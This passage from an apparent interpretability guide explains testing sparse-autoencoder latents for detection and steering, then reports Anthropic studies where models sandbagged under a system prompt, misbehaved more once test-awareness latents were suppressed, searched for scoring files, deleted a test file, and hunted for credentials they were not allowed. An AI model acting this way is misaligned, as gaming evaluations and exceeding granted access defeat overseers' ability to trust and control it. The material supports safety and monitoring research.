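| No steering | not applicable | 10% | 1% | 90% |
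| Latent A | 0.98 | 11% | 1% | 90% |
| Latent B | 0.85 | 75% | 40% | 71% |
| Latent C | 0.80 | 38% | 3% | 89% |

Latent A is the best detector but has almost no effect on the answers. The museum should reject it for steering but could still use it to find visitors' questions about local history.

Real latents can fail in this way too. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* describes steering a model whose system prompt made it underperform. Latents labelled as being about achieving the best performance and emphasising accuracy seemed likely to restore its abilities, but steering with them had no significant effect at any strength tested. Some latents related to evaluation awareness or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) restored more performance than unrelated latents did, but steering may have worked by adding noise that disrupted the underperformance.

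Latent B has the strongest effect, but it makes the assistant bring up local history in 40% of the answers where it is irrelevant, and it lowers accuracy by 19 points. The museum may have set the steering strength too high. To find out, it can lower the strength until B matches C's 38% rate of relevant mentions, and then compare the two. If B still produces irrelevant mentions 15% of the time and has an accuracy of 84%, C is better at the same level of effect, and the museum should reject B.

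Latent C has a moderate and contained effect, but the apparent one-point drop in accuracy is uncertain. If the museum asked 500 questions with steering and 500 different ones without it, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 3. If the museum can't accept a loss of 5 points, it needs a larger test.

The museum also has to compare C with a prompt. Suppose an instruction to mention local history where relevant raises relevant mentions to 70%, with irrelevant mentions at 2% and accuracy at 90%. The museum should use the prompt, even though C passed its own tests. C would be worth using only if the prompt had some other problem, for example if the assistant stopped following it in long conversations.

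### What to use when a latent fails

For detection, the usual fallback is a linear probe, if there are enough labelled examples to train one. If several latents each cover part of the concept, a user can also combine them, for example by counting the concept as present when any of them fires. This raises recall but also increases false alarms. Five latents that each misfire on 0.1% of messages could together misfire on 0.5%.

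For steering, a prompt is the first alternative to try because it takes little effort and often works best. It is less suitable when the instruction itself would change the behaviour under study. For example, telling a model that it isn't in a test might make it suspect that it is. In that case, a user can build a supervised vector from examples with and without the desired behaviour, or use a group of latents, particularly if the single latents are too weak.

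Each fallback has to pass the same tests on deployment-like data, because a supervised vector can lower accuracy and a probe can learn an accidental pattern in its training examples. If no method meets the limits, the remaining choices are to collect more data, have people do the task, or give up on it.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

A latent that is too unreliable for detection or steering can still help a researcher discover a concept they hadn't thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that this is the main strength of SAEs. They distinguish tasks that start with a known concept, such as detection, steering and attempts to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, from tasks that look for unknown concepts, such as finding out which properties of a headline attract readers.

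When the concept is already known, a probe avoids the information lost in an SAE, and a prompt can draw on the model's instruction-following training. Probes and prompts are less suited to finding candidate concepts, whereas an SAE produces thousands, many of them specific enough to be informative.

Peng and colleagues use this list to generate hypotheses. Their method trains an SAE on embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts), then selects the latents that best predict a variable such as readers' engagement with headlines. A language model labels these latents, and each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including topic modelling and prompting a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

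Their second example is a study of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. After the first line, which ended in "it", a latent for "rabbit" was already active, and the model went on to end the second line with that word. This suggested that the model plans the rhyme before it writes the second line, and the researchers confirmed it with interventions. (The study used transcoders rather than ordinary SAEs.)

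Errors also matter less in discovery, because a researcher can check a hypothesis without relying on the latent that suggested it. If a latent fires on only a fifth of the headlines about protests, the researcher can still label every headline as about protests or not, then test whether the protest headlines attract more readers. When the latent is used as a filter, each case it misses is an error in the filter's output.

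But checking hypotheses can only remove false ones. A concept may never appear on the list if it has no latent of its own, or if absorption makes its latent miss the relevant texts. The positive evidence is also not fully independent, because the same five researchers wrote both the position paper and the study of hypothesis generation.

The line between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones isn't as clean as Peng and colleagues suggest. Goodfire's detector of personal data acts on a known concept and did well on real messages, although it combined many latents. Peng and colleagues also accept that better methods could make SAEs more competitive at acting on known concepts. It is still a sensible default to look for concepts with an SAE and to expect another method to be better at detecting or steering them until a test shows otherwise.

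### How Anthropic has used latents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its safety tests, describes how researchers used latents to study whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised test scenarios.

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model taken during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then looked for latents whose activations rose between an early snapshot and the final model. Several of the ten latents that rose most on tests of misconduct were for fake or fictional content. To interpret a latent, the researchers read texts that activated it and listed the tokens its decoder direction promotes. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people labelled selected latents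 by hand.

They then steered against ten latents and four vectors built from contrasting prompts. One test had 100 scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. Without steering, the model showed no misconduct, and over 80% of its responses mentioned that the scenario might be a test. Steering against any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common, and for some directions misconduct rose, to at most 8% or 9%.

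As a control, the researchers steered against ten random latents with pushes of the same length. These reduced the remarks less and caused no misconduct, which is evidence that the size of the push alone didn't produce the results. Several of the chosen directions raised misconduct, so the effect is less likely to be due to luck in choosing a single latent.

Misconduct rose to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without seriously damaging the output, and they left out transcripts that a classifier marked as nonsense. Anthropic says that more systematic methods would increase confidence in experiments like these.

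In longer simulated conversations, steering against the latent for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers also tried this latent and three others as classifiers on an earlier snapshot's responses to the 100 tempting scenarios, with ten responses per scenario. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents' activations predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance.

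Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger-scale use of latents for detection. The researchers used pairs of contrasting texts to choose latents for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, then ran them on transcripts sampled from post-training. They flagged a transcript when a latent's highest value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained.

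By design, each latent flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set. If 50 such latents fired independently, about 40% of those transcripts would get at least one flag. That rate would be unacceptable in a filter that blocks messages, but here a flag only leads to further checks. In one case, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored. The description of the method includes examples of what the method found but no estimate of its recall.

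Screening could also miss a problem because the SAE has no latent for it. In another case, a model deleted a test file, and a tool that describes activations in words mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, though such descriptions can contain invented details. The researchers found no latent for awareness of being graded and suspect that their SAE was too small to have learned one.

Anthropic also found that the effects of single latents often changed during post-training, so a steering result from one snapshot may not apply to the next. The researchers used three vectors built from contrasting prompts, rather than latents, to reduce the model's awareness of tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls SAE latents practical tools for investigating a model's behaviour. Researchers also used latents this way in the two cases above, where they examined the results and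 no latent automatically blocked anything.

### What causal tests leave open

Suppose a latent has the label "planning a cyberattack". It separates attack plans from small talk with an AUC of 0.96, ablating it stops the model from producing attack plans, and adding it produces more of them. These results show that the latent can detect attack plans among small talk and that it influences whether the model writes them. They don't show that the label is right, because the latent could represent long technical planning in general:

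| Test | Expected if it means attack planning | Expected if it means technical planning |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on attack plans | yes | yes |
| Fires on small talk | no | no |
| Ablation spoils attack plans | yes | yes |
| Fires on a plan to debug a compiler | no | yes |
| Ablation spoils the debugging plan | no | yes |

Only the last two tests can separate the two meanings, so repeating the first three won't help. The last two also reveal errors that would matter in use. If the latent represents technical planning, a monitor based on it will flag ordinary programmers, and suppressing it will make the model worse at programming.

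Someone who deploys a latent needs to test the alternative labels that would predict different results on the inputs they expect. If two labels differ only on text about programming, choosing the wrong one might do no harm on a service where nobody discusses programming. But there is no standard way to list the alternatives, and nobody can test them all. Two researchers may also agree on every result and still prefer different labels.

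In the Sonnet 4.5 study, the directions that the researchers steered against could have combined awareness of tests with a tendency to behave ethically. If so, removing that tendency could have caused the misconduct. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the latents' activating texts seemed to concern ethics, but can't rule it out.

In the Mythos Preview study, researchers steered a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" on a transcript in which the model searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Steering against the latent reduced the searching, and the model did its task by ordinary means. Although the label didn't suggest it, steering towards the latent also reduced the searching, because the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such latents increased misconduct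 and stronger steering reduced it.

Anthropic suggests that these latents represent both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. The emotion vectors closest to the "unsafe and risky code" latent were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", although their cosines with it were only about 0.13. Whether or not this explanation is right, anyone who plans to use such a latent has to test steering in both directions and at several strengths on the intended task.
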